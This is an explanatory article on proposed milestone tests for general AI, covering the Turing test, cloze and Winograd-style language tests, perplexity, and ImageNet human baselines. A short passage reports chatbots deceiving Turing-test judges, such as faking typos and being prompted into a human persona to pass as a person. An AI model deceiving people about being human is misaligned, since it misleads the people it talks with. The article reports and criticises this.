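# Benchmarks for general intelligence: fill-in-the-blank language tests, human-level image recognition and robot ball-throwing as milestones

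## What a milestone test for general intelligence is meant to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly a person's mental range, able to hold a conversation, learn a new job and cope with situations nobody prepared it for. No single measurement captures that range, so people have proposed concrete tasks they can score to track how close AI has come. Three common kinds are filling in words missing from a text, recognising what a photograph shows as reliably as people do, and performing physical skills such as throwing a ball at a target.

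A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The word comes from land surveyors, who cut a groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured other heights from that mark (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a definition that later writers have borrowed, in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods.

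Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 photographs, agrees on a label for each, and counts how many a system labels correctly. The photographs are the test set, the examples used to score the system. The system should not have seen them in training, because a good score might then reflect only memory. Suppose also that 200 volunteers label the same photographs and get 94 percent right on average. That figure is a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. A milestone is a stated level of performance that counts as progress toward human-level AI, such as matching the volunteers' 94 percent. Matching ornithologists who score 94 percent on photographs of warblers would be a different milestone.

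### Tests and definitions

Researchers can use a milestone test without defining general intelligence, because the test only has to supply evidence about a few cases. A definition would have to cover every case, including systems nobody has thought of yet.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) is a good place to see the difference, because it offers a definition exact enough to write down. After sorting through what psychologists have said on the subject, it settles on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turns this into mathematics:

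$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent (the system being tested), E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The agent's intelligence, ϒ, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

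Nobody can compute this sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that a practical test would have to sample some environments and replace K with something computable. That version would have the same kinds of weaknesses as other tests.

The main weakness is that a system can do well on a test without having much of what the definition describes. Legg and Hutter imagine a machine that consists of separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Psychologists can safely assume that a human test-taker is not built like that, but the assumption fails for a computer. Such a machine would count as intelligent under the psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence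 as whatever intelligence tests measure.

### The Turing test as a measure of progress

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is still the best-known milestone. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell the two apart.

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), complained that the Turing test can detect only complete success. A player who slipped up in 10 percent of what he said would almost always lose, so a research group could take its program from hopeless to mostly convincing without the test showing any progress. In 2007, when every system was a long way from passing, Legg and Hutter noted that almost no research aimed at the test and that it gave little guidance on what to work on next.

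Modern versions of the test report a percentage, but this is only a small improvement. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games and recorded how often judges picked each machine as the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36 percent without that persona. The model was the same in both conditions, so the 37-point difference came from the persona. The percentage also reveals little about systems below the threshold. GPT-4o, a large language model that could write working code, won 21 percent of its games, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent.

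The Turing test also rewards deception. One winner of the Loebner competition, a Turing-test contest for chatbots, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and backspaced to correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that the game calls for "an artificial con artist". Knowledge can also count against a contestant. Legg and Hutter retell the case of a judge who mistook a human contestant for a machine, reasoning that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

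The psychologist Stevan Harnad rejected this criticism. In *The Turing Test Is Not a Trick*, he argued that the test sets a scientific target, a machine whose performance is totally indistinguishable from a person's, and that fooling people was never the point. This is a sound final goal, but it calls for a far more searching test than the ones people run. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges made small talk 61 percent of the time and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games.

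Even whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on how the test is set up. In a Finnish version described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final calls were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, which is about what guessing would give. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's own instructions as closely as they could in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), and only one participant mistook the language model for a human. The choice of model and the length of the games may each explain part of the difference.

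Jones and Bergen make a fair case for the format. A judge can press on whatever looks weak, so a machine cannot pass by memorising answers. Researchers who use fixed questions lose that safeguard but gain a score that can show gradual progress. Legg and Hutter discuss an early example, Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 bit for people.

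### Rohrer's seven criteria

Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* (2010) proposed seven properties for a better test: fitness, breadth, specificity, low cost, simplicity, range and task focus.

Fitness means that success on the benchmark solves the right problem. Rohrer gives the example of a company that measures employee well-being by the number of reported injuries, where the surest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to work. Breadth means that success requires a wide range of problem-solving ability, so a chess program fails on breadth however well it plays. Specificity means that the benchmark gives a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. Rohrer suggested comparing machines with people of different ages, and even with other species, so that a system might score like a typical four-year-old.

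A benchmark has low cost if it takes little money, time and equipment. A robot competition keeps these down by using one course and one set of judges for all entrants. A benchmark has simplicity if someone with a high-school education can understand it from a short description, such as "hit the target with the ball". Range means that the same scale works for both crude and superhuman systems. For example, the distance in centimetres between ball and bullseye is meaningful both for a robot that can barely throw and for one that beats professionals. Task focus means that only performance counts, so a neural network and a hand-written logic program get the same mark for the same answer.

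It is hard to meet all seven criteria at once, mainly because of breadth. Each new kind of task needs its own equipment, instructions, scoring rule and human baseline, which makes the test more expensive, and with forty tasks it is hard to explain in a sentence what a score of 61 percent means. The formula for universal intelligence is the extreme case. It is as broad as a test can be, but it fails Rohrer's low-cost criterion because it is incomputable and so has no practical value as a benchmark. A wide range of difficulty also adds to the cost, because a test needs easy items for weak systems and very hard ones for strong systems. Without the hard items, a test soon reaches saturation, where the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them.

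Rohrer observed that AI researchers had habitually given up breadth to keep the goal of human-level performance, partly because narrow tasks produce more eye-catching results and attract more funding. Rohrer's follow-up, *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), ran into the same difficulty when it sketched two benchmarks. In the "direction task", a human coach talks a machine through a job it has never done, in a place it has never been. Rohrer called this task extremely broad and conceded that it might be idealistic. The alternative was an "AGI battery" of more specific tasks, such as finding and retrieving an object, which were within reach of the systems of the day.

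### Two attempts at a full set of tests

A battery still needs a principle for choosing its tests. Twelve researchers who had met at a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, took theirs from child development. Their paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), presents a map with two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from infant reaching and grasping to adult logic. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and tools around them.

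This map contains seven scenarios, each a set of tasks in a particular setting. A system might learn video games it has not seen before, attend a preschool as a robot or a virtual character, work through the grade-school reading curriculum, retell a story as a film or a film as a story, or join a high-school class. Another scenario is walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted a robot would ever do. The remaining scenario, in the far corner of the map, is AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's criterion, the ability to learn the jobs that people do for pay.

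The coffee test partly avoids Rohrer's trade-off, because it can be described in one sentence yet requires vision, speech, planning, dexterity and manners. Adams and colleagues thought it would be very hard to cheat, since programming in the right movements for every kitchen would cost more than building a robot that can learn. The test is demanding to run, though, because every trial needs a stranger willing to offer their house.

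To keep the tasks from clustering around whatever a given setting makes easy, the group also listed 14 areas of competence, among them memory, social interaction and building things, and required the tasks for each scenario to cover all of them. Someone could still pass by writing a separate specialised program for each task and adding a selector that picks the right one, which the group called the "big switch statement" approach. To guard against this, they proposed using moderately broad families of tasks and settings that the builders do not know in advance, such as any preschool rather than one particular preschool.

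Adams and colleagues offered a rough rule for reading the results. A system that did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competence areas would be interesting progress, 50 percent across several scenarios would be very substantial progress, and 90 percent would mean "almost there". These thresholds are judgments, and they admitted that they had no precise measure of progress. The 90 percent threshold looks the least reliable, because the hard problems could well be in the remaining 10 percent.

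Four years later, Adams made another attempt with two IBM colleagues. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) modelled its test on the Olympic decathlon, where an athlete can lose every event to specialists and still win on total points. It listed about twenty candidate events, including image understanding, translation, planning and "embodiment", the control of a body. Each event would combine a few abilities, again to guard against the selector trick. All events would use the same five levels, with the first four based on the scores of large numbers of people recruited online and the fifth reserved for performance clearly above the best human level.

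Adams, Banavar and Campbell proposed to make such a broad test practical by automating it. Software would generate new test items and mark the answers, much as websites generate the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. In the object-identification event, for example, a program would overlay fragments of many images and count how many objects the contestant named correctly. Automation biases the test towards pictures and text, because software cannot create a new physical room, and the sample embodiment event takes place in a virtual world. Calculating a total score is also a problem, because somebody has to decide how much translation is worth relative to planning, and the three researchers expected agreement on that to be difficult.

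Both articles are proposals and give no scores for any system. Work on such tests continues. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes testing each with private tasks, to show where every system falls within the distribution of adult human scores. It reports large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning and social cognition.

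### Language, perception and physical skill

Instead of running a full battery of tests, researchers can sample a few abilities. The 2012 preschool had a circle of chairs for conversation and a corner for kicking and throwing balls, and the I-athlon had events for language, images and physical skills. Fill-in-the-blank tests, image recognition and ball throwing each cover a small part of the same range, in language, perception and physical skill respectively. They are cheap and easy to explain, and they produce numerical scores. The forecasting group AI Impacts has collected similar concrete tasks (AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks bleg*). But each of the three is a single, well-defined task, so engineers could build a system that does it and nothing else, and researchers disagree about how much success on such narrow tasks reveals about general capability.

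A system would pass the language test by restoring the missing words in unfamiliar passages as often as a stated group of readers does. It would pass the perception test by labelling new photographs at least as accurately as people do under the same rules. A robot would pass the physical test by hitting a target as often as a person throwing the same ball from the same distance.

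## Fill-in-the-blank language tests

A cloze item is a passage with a word or phrase removed, which the test-taker must restore. Wilson Taylor introduced the format in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The more of the missing words people guessed correctly, the more readable he took the passage to be. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the tendency to complete a familiar but unfinished pattern, such as a circle with a gap in it.

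Taylor deleted words mechanically, regardless of what they were. Matuschak, in a reader's note headed *Taylor, W. L. (1953). "Cloze Procedure"*, stresses the contrast with an ordinary school exam, where the teacher picks the missing words to check particular facts. AI researchers later also had to choose between random and selected blanks.

Taylor soon found that the scores also reflected individual differences in readers' comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, as he reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (Taylor, 1956). The same procedure could therefore be used to grade test-takers as well as texts.

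### Shannon's letter-guessing experiment

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already run a similar experiment with letters. In his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, including spaces, and was told the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right, or 69 percent. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

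In a second version, the guesser kept trying until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. In one passage of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight.

Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits of information per character. A text in which all 27 characters were equally likely would have 4.76 bits per character. English has far fewer, because a reader can often predict the next character.

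The number of tries gives only a range for the entropy. Suppose a guesser finds the right letter on the first try 80 percent of the time and on the second try 20 percent of the time. She might have been 80 percent sure every time, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty per letter. Or she might have been certain of 60 percent of the letters and torn evenly between two candidates for the rest, which would give the same counts with only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on try number *i*, the entropy *H* satisfies

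$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

When the guesser could see the previous 100 characters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. This wide range is based on only 100 guessed characters from one book, a biography of Thomas Jefferson.

A statistical model had reached this range by 1996. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites its result of 1.22 bits per character and says it was unclear whether the problem had been solved, because of uncertainty about the human benchmark rather than the models.

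### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Shannon had to work backwards from people's guesses because people cannot easily state a probability for every letter. A language model, a program that predicts text, assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so researchers can score it by the probability it gave to the word that actually appeared.

Take the blank in "She poured milk into her ___". Suppose a model gives "coffee" a probability of 1/2, "tea" 1/4, "cereal" 1/8 and "glass" 1/8. If the missing word is "tea", the model's loss on this blank is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. The loss would be 1 bit for "coffee" and 3 bits for "cereal" or "glass". Cross-entropy is the average loss over many blanks, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

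$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid c_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{L}$$

Here *N* is the number of blanks, *w*ᵢ is the word that belongs in blank *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the surrounding text given to the model.

If writers finish such sentences in the proportions the model predicts, its cross-entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, and its perplexity is about 3.4. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. A model that gave all four words an equal chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

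Suppose a second model gives "coffee" 97 percent and the other three words 1 percent each. Both models' top guess is "coffee", so both are right half the time. But the second model loses 6.6 bits whenever the answer is another word, and its perplexity is about 10. Perplexity penalises this misplaced confidence, but accuracy doesn't because it depends only on the top guess.

Perplexity figures are comparable only if they use the same unit of text. Most language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting the end of a word from its beginning is usually easier than predicting the whole word, so perplexity per token differs from perplexity per word.

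### What a blank can test

The case for using blanks to measure understanding is that the missing word can depend on almost anything. Compare three examples:

- "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table." Grammar is enough to get "are" or "were".
- "Marie Curie was born in the city of ___." The answer is a fact, Warsaw.
- "Anna put her passport in the drawer and went out. While she was away, Ben moved it to the shelf. When she came back, she looked for it first in the ___." The passport is on the shelf, but Anna doesn't know that, so the answer is "drawer". A reader has to keep track of where the passport is and also of where Anna believes it to be.

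A system that could fill every blank of the third kind as well as a careful reader would need to represent places, objects and beliefs. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, argue on these grounds that word prediction can probe almost any aspect of text understanding. Such tests are also easy to build, since any book provides items and anyone who reads the language can check them.

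However, few blanks in ordinary text are like the one about Anna. Language teachers debated this problem long before AI researchers did. McKamey (2014), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, reports that some researchers think traditional cloze tests, which delete every *n*th word, mostly measure sentence-level knowledge and miss higher-order reading skills.

Paperno and colleagues' data support the objection. They had several programs predict the last word of each of about 5,000 passages chosen at random from novels. An n-gram model, which counts how often short runs of words occur, got 19 percent right, and the best neural network got 22 percent. Counting phrases therefore worked nearly as well as the most advanced method tested, so a score on random blanks would be a poor measure of understanding.

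Test designers usually respond by choosing the blanks carefully. An early attempt was the Microsoft Research sentence completion challenge of 2011, which took its items from books but gave only one sentence of context. The Children's Book Test, which researchers at Facebook released in 2015, gave 20 sentences of a story and removed a word from the 21st. But Paperno and colleagues report that, in a sample of its items, when people could guess the word from the whole excerpt, they could often guess it from the last sentence alone. In about a fifth of cases, people could not guess it even with the whole excerpt.

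### LAMBADA

Paperno and colleagues tried to keep only blanks that require the wider context. They took passages of about five or six sentences from 5,325 unpublished novels, so that a system could not rely on having read about the plot elsewhere. The task is always to supply the last word.

First, they ran four simple language models and dropped any passage whose last word was too easy for one of them. Then they paid people online to guess the last word of the remaining passages. One person read the whole passage. If that person guessed correctly, a second person tried. If the second was also correct, up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each, and one correct guess disqualified the passage. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people survived, at an average cost of $1.24 each. The finished dataset has 10,022 passages, 5,153 of them in the test set.

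In one example, a woman tells a man that she thought she was going to lose the baby. He says he was scared too. She is surprised and points out that the baby wasn't exactly planned. He replies, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?"

From the final sentence alone, the blank could be "dog", "cold" or "heart attack". With the rest of the conversation, the answer is "miscarriage". To work this out, a reader has to connect the blank with "lose the baby" several lines earlier and see that the man took her remark as an accusation and is rejecting it. The word "a" also rules out "abortion", which would need "an".

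None of the language models in the 2016 paper got more than 0.1 percent of the passages right. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage got 7.3 percent right, because nearly half the answers are names and more than 80 percent of all answers appear earlier in the passage. That last figure somewhat weakens the claim that the test measures deep understanding, since a system can score well by picking the right word from the passage.

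The selection process partly fixed both the human and machine scores on LAMBADA in advance. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that simple language models were bound to fail, since the first filter had removed the passages such models could handle. People score near-perfectly because the dataset contains only passages that two people in a row had already solved. The first readers missed the last word in about 85 percent of the passages they saw, even with the full context, and those passages were excluded.

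Within a few years, pretrained language models overcame machines' difficulty with these tests. Developers train such a model on a huge collection of text, typically by having it predict each token from the ones before, and only then test it on particular tasks. In effect, the training consists of billions of cloze items with the blank at the end. The lowest perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 768 in 2016 to about 3 for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which had no practice on LAMBADA passages. The two systems had different vocabularies, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

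OpenAI put human perplexity on the same test at 1 to 2. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues could not find a source for this estimate and concluded that it was probably an educated guess based on how the dataset was made (*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, 2022).

### Winograd schemas

Another way to choose blanks is to write the sentences by hand, in pairs that differ by a word. Hector Levesque proposed this in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped create the test and one of whom helped solve it, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

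The best-known pair begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too". "It" means the trophy if the last word is "large", because a big object won't fit in a smaller container, and the suitcase if the last word is "small". Readers work this out without noticing that "it" is ambiguous.

The pairing helps prevent a program from scoring well with a simple rule, such as always choosing the noun nearer to the pronoun. That rule gives "suitcase" both times, so it is right for one sentence and wrong for the other. Because the test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, a program following the rule would score 50 percent on average.

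Levesque also excluded pairs with an easy giveaway. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast doesn't qualify either, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Sentences that meet all the conditions are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the published ones, managed about three pairs an hour. The standard test has only 273 sentences.

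The one formal contest took place in 2016. In the qualifying round, six programs attempted 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from books, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the entrants had written the knowledge needed for the published examples into their programs, which did not help with new questions.

Pretrained models succeeded by treating the pronoun as a blank. The program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and the language model calculates which sentence is more probable. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) collected the scores up to that year. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, in the table below, are pretrained language models.

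| Year | Test-taker | Correct on the Winograd test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neural network with added commonsense knowledge | 52.8 |
| 2018 | Program that searches the web for evidence | 57.1 |
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.8 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| 2019 | BERT, with practice on similar problems | 72.2 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with practice on WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| 2015 | People, first study | 92.1 |
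| 2019 | People, second study | 96.5 |

These historical scores rose from near chance to near human level in about three years. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who had expected success to require common sense, concluded that it had not. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers with brute-force techniques for one narrow kind of sentence. The language researcher Eduard Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

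It is less clear how the models did it. Some sentences had giveaways after all, which explains part of the models' success but can't be the main explanation. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees. A 2018 analysis found 37 such sentences, 13.6 percent of the test. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the others would score about 57 percent, far short of 90.

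Some models had also been trained on the test sentences. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58 percent of the Winograd examples. Experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, which Kocijan and colleagues describe, are more telling. When Elazar's team changed the training, the form of the questions and the scoring to prevent such shortcuts, the models' scores fell significantly. The models had learned something real about pronouns, but it was less robust than a 90 percent score suggested.

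### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues responded with a bigger and harder version. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, had other workers check them, and used an algorithm to remove problems that a simple classifier could solve from statistical patterns. This left 12,282 problems, including a test set of 1,767. They released the easier problems they had removed as extra training material, bringing the total to about 44,000.

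WinoGrande has a blank where the Winograd test has a pronoun. In one item, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time to get ready for school. The test-taker chooses which of the two names fills the blank. Humans scored 94.0 percent, based on the majority answer of three workers for each question. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1 percent.

RoBERTa scored 59 percent with 800 training examples and needed all 41,000 to reach 79 percent. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 118,000 to match people, who need none. Because a score on this test depends partly on how many examples a system was trained on, a milestone would have to specify the number allowed.

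Scale also reduced quality. Kocijan and colleagues complain that WinoGrande items often fall well short of Levesque's rules. Gevers and colleagues reviewed the 1,267 validation items, which researchers commonly use because the test answers are private, and removed 82 for faults such as bad grammar or an obvious giveaway.

They then reworded the rest so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. All ten models they tried did worse on the new wording. For example, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 percent. Memorisation seemed to have little to do with the drop. Because the situations had not changed, the drop suggests that the models' grasp of them was fragile. However, some of it may come from a change in scoring, since the models' choice originally depended on how probable the words after the blank were, and after the rewording it depended on the probability of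 the answer itself.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers still report scores on these tests, but mostly to compare models or designs with one another rather than with people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing a few examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, gives a score of 81.5 percent for the largest model, which was given no examples.

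DeepSeek tested the base model, before the further training that teaches it to reason at length, and the finished model would probably do better. The score therefore doesn't show that a leading model of 2026 has less common sense than GPT-4, or that it remains 12 points short of people. It is also a poor measure of progress. DeepSeek's three base models scored 78.9, 79.5 and 81.5 percent on WinoGrande, so the test barely separates them, even though none is close to 100 percent. On a test of short factual questions, the same three scored 28, 30 and 55 percent. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) dropped WinoGrande from its list of benchmarks but kept HellaSwag, a related test in which the system chooses the most sensible ending for a passage.

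Researchers now use LAMBADA to study small models. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, uses it to compare 13 models of 1.3 billion parameters each, tiny by current standards. They get between 45 and 51 percent of the words right, with perplexities from 10 to 14. For very small models, LAMBADA can be more useful than its successors. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that all its models scored at or near chance on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, so it relies on LAMBADA and a grammar test to tell them apart.

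Even for this modest purpose, the scoring rule matters. Under the usual rule, which *Voltic* (2026) follows, a model has to predict every token of the missing word. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) counts only the last token, so the model may already be given the beginning of the word. The model scores more than 80 percent this way, and the paper warns against comparing that score with other published results. Readers who saw only the two headline scores might think that SymbolicLight was far ahead of Nvidia's models.

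### People and models predicting the same text

All of these tests use blanks selected to be easy for people. Shlegeris and colleagues instead had people and models predict the same ordinary web pages, token by token.

In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses. Each player saw the start of a web page, guessed the next token and saw the right answer before moving on to the next one, much as in Shannon's game. On average, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

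Part of the gap may come from the format, because people do not naturally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether it shrank because the players had struggled with word fragments or because the filter had removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Other studies of people guessing words found similar rates. In 1997, eight people who could see the words on both sides of a gap filled in 26 percent of the missing words. In 2022, a group of 50 people predicted 28 percent of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36 percent.

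The second experiment aimed at perplexity, which is harder to measure because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, the players saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, and stated how likely each was to be right. These answers give ratios of probabilities. If *h*(*x*) is the probability that a person would give to token *x*, and *y* is the real next token, then

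$$h(y) = \left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens, and used the same method for models so that the comparison would be fair. People came out worse than the small GPT-2.

This result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 positions in the text, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating probabilities even when they have a good sense of what comes next. Shlegeris and colleagues claim only "reasonable evidence" that human perplexity is high.

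An earlier, widely repeated estimate put human perplexity at about 12 per word, better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject this estimate, which came from asking people how human-like some sentences seemed, fitting a curve to the ratings of weak language models, and extending the curve far beyond the data. Shannon's experiment also leaves human perplexity uncertain. An average English word has 4.5 letters and a space, so his bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character correspond to a perplexity between about 10 and 140 per word.

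The accuracy results alone show that "human-level" is a poor target for raw prediction. Small models passed it years ago, when they still wrote much less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing well requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones, including the names, dates and turns of phrase another writer might have used. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may outpredict people simply because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. A language milestone based on human performance therefore makes sense only for blanks that people can reliably fill, and its value depends on how those blanks are chosen.

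## Image recognition at human level

The best-known evidence that computers recognise images as well as people do comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. Research teams entered programs that had to name an object in each of at least 100,000 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2015 one program's error rate fell below the rate the organisers had measured for a person, and claims of superhuman vision followed.

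### How the ImageNet challenge worked

ImageNet itself is a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog a kind of mammal. By August 2014 the collection had about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they and the other organisers turned part of it into a benchmark.

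The organizers of the ImageNet challenge began by choosing 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, so a list that included "whippet" could not also include "dog". In 2012 they replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

The organisers searched Flickr and other sites for photographs, using each category's name and its synonyms. They also added words from broader categories ("whippet dog") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more varied pictures.

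Online workers then checked the results. Each worker saw the definition of one category and a set of candidate photographs, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each photograph, with more votes for harder categories, since it takes more people to settle whether something is a Burmese cat than whether it is a cat. Workers judged only one category at a time, so nobody listed everything in a picture. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects.

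From 2012 the challenge had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a program during development, and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams sent their programs' answers to a server for marking. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) put the share of wrong labels among the validation images at closer to 20 percent.

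The simplest score is top-1 error, the share of images for which a program's best guess does not match the official label. Suppose a photograph labelled "strawberry" shows a strawberry and an apple. A program that answers "apple" has recognised something that is really there, but top-1 error counts the answer as wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five:

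$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{1 \le j \le 5} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of images, *C*ᵢ is the official label of image *i*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the program's *j*th guess for that image. The function *d* is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 otherwise, so an image's error is 0 if any of the guesses is correct.

The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised a program more for confusing a dog with a container ship than for confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

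Scores improved quickly. The winning entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2 percent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet brought the error down to 16.4 percent, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2 percent. Neural networks also won in 2013, with an error of 11.7 percent, and in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7 percent.

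### Where the human figure came from

To measure how well a person would do at the same task, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the person to choose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard. Their most common mistake was to overlook the right category because they did not know it was on the list.

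The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1 percent. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8 percent. The second practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error of 12.0 percent, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8 percent on that sample. In nearly half of their mistakes, the second annotator had failed to consider the correct category.

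The figure of about 5 percent that later work quotes as human performance is therefore one person's score after a lot of practice. The annotators averaged about a minute per image and could take several minutes on a picture of an unfamiliar dog or monkey.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet often made errors for different reasons. Confusion between similar species or breeds accounted for 37 percent of the annotator's errors but only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. Another 24 percent of the annotator's errors came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand, which accounted for 21 percent of its errors and none of the annotator's. A person can guess from a few feathers near a hand that the hand is holding a quill. Photographs altered by colour filters accounted for another 13 percent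 of GoogLeNet's errors, and drawings, statues, plush toys and the like for 6 percent.

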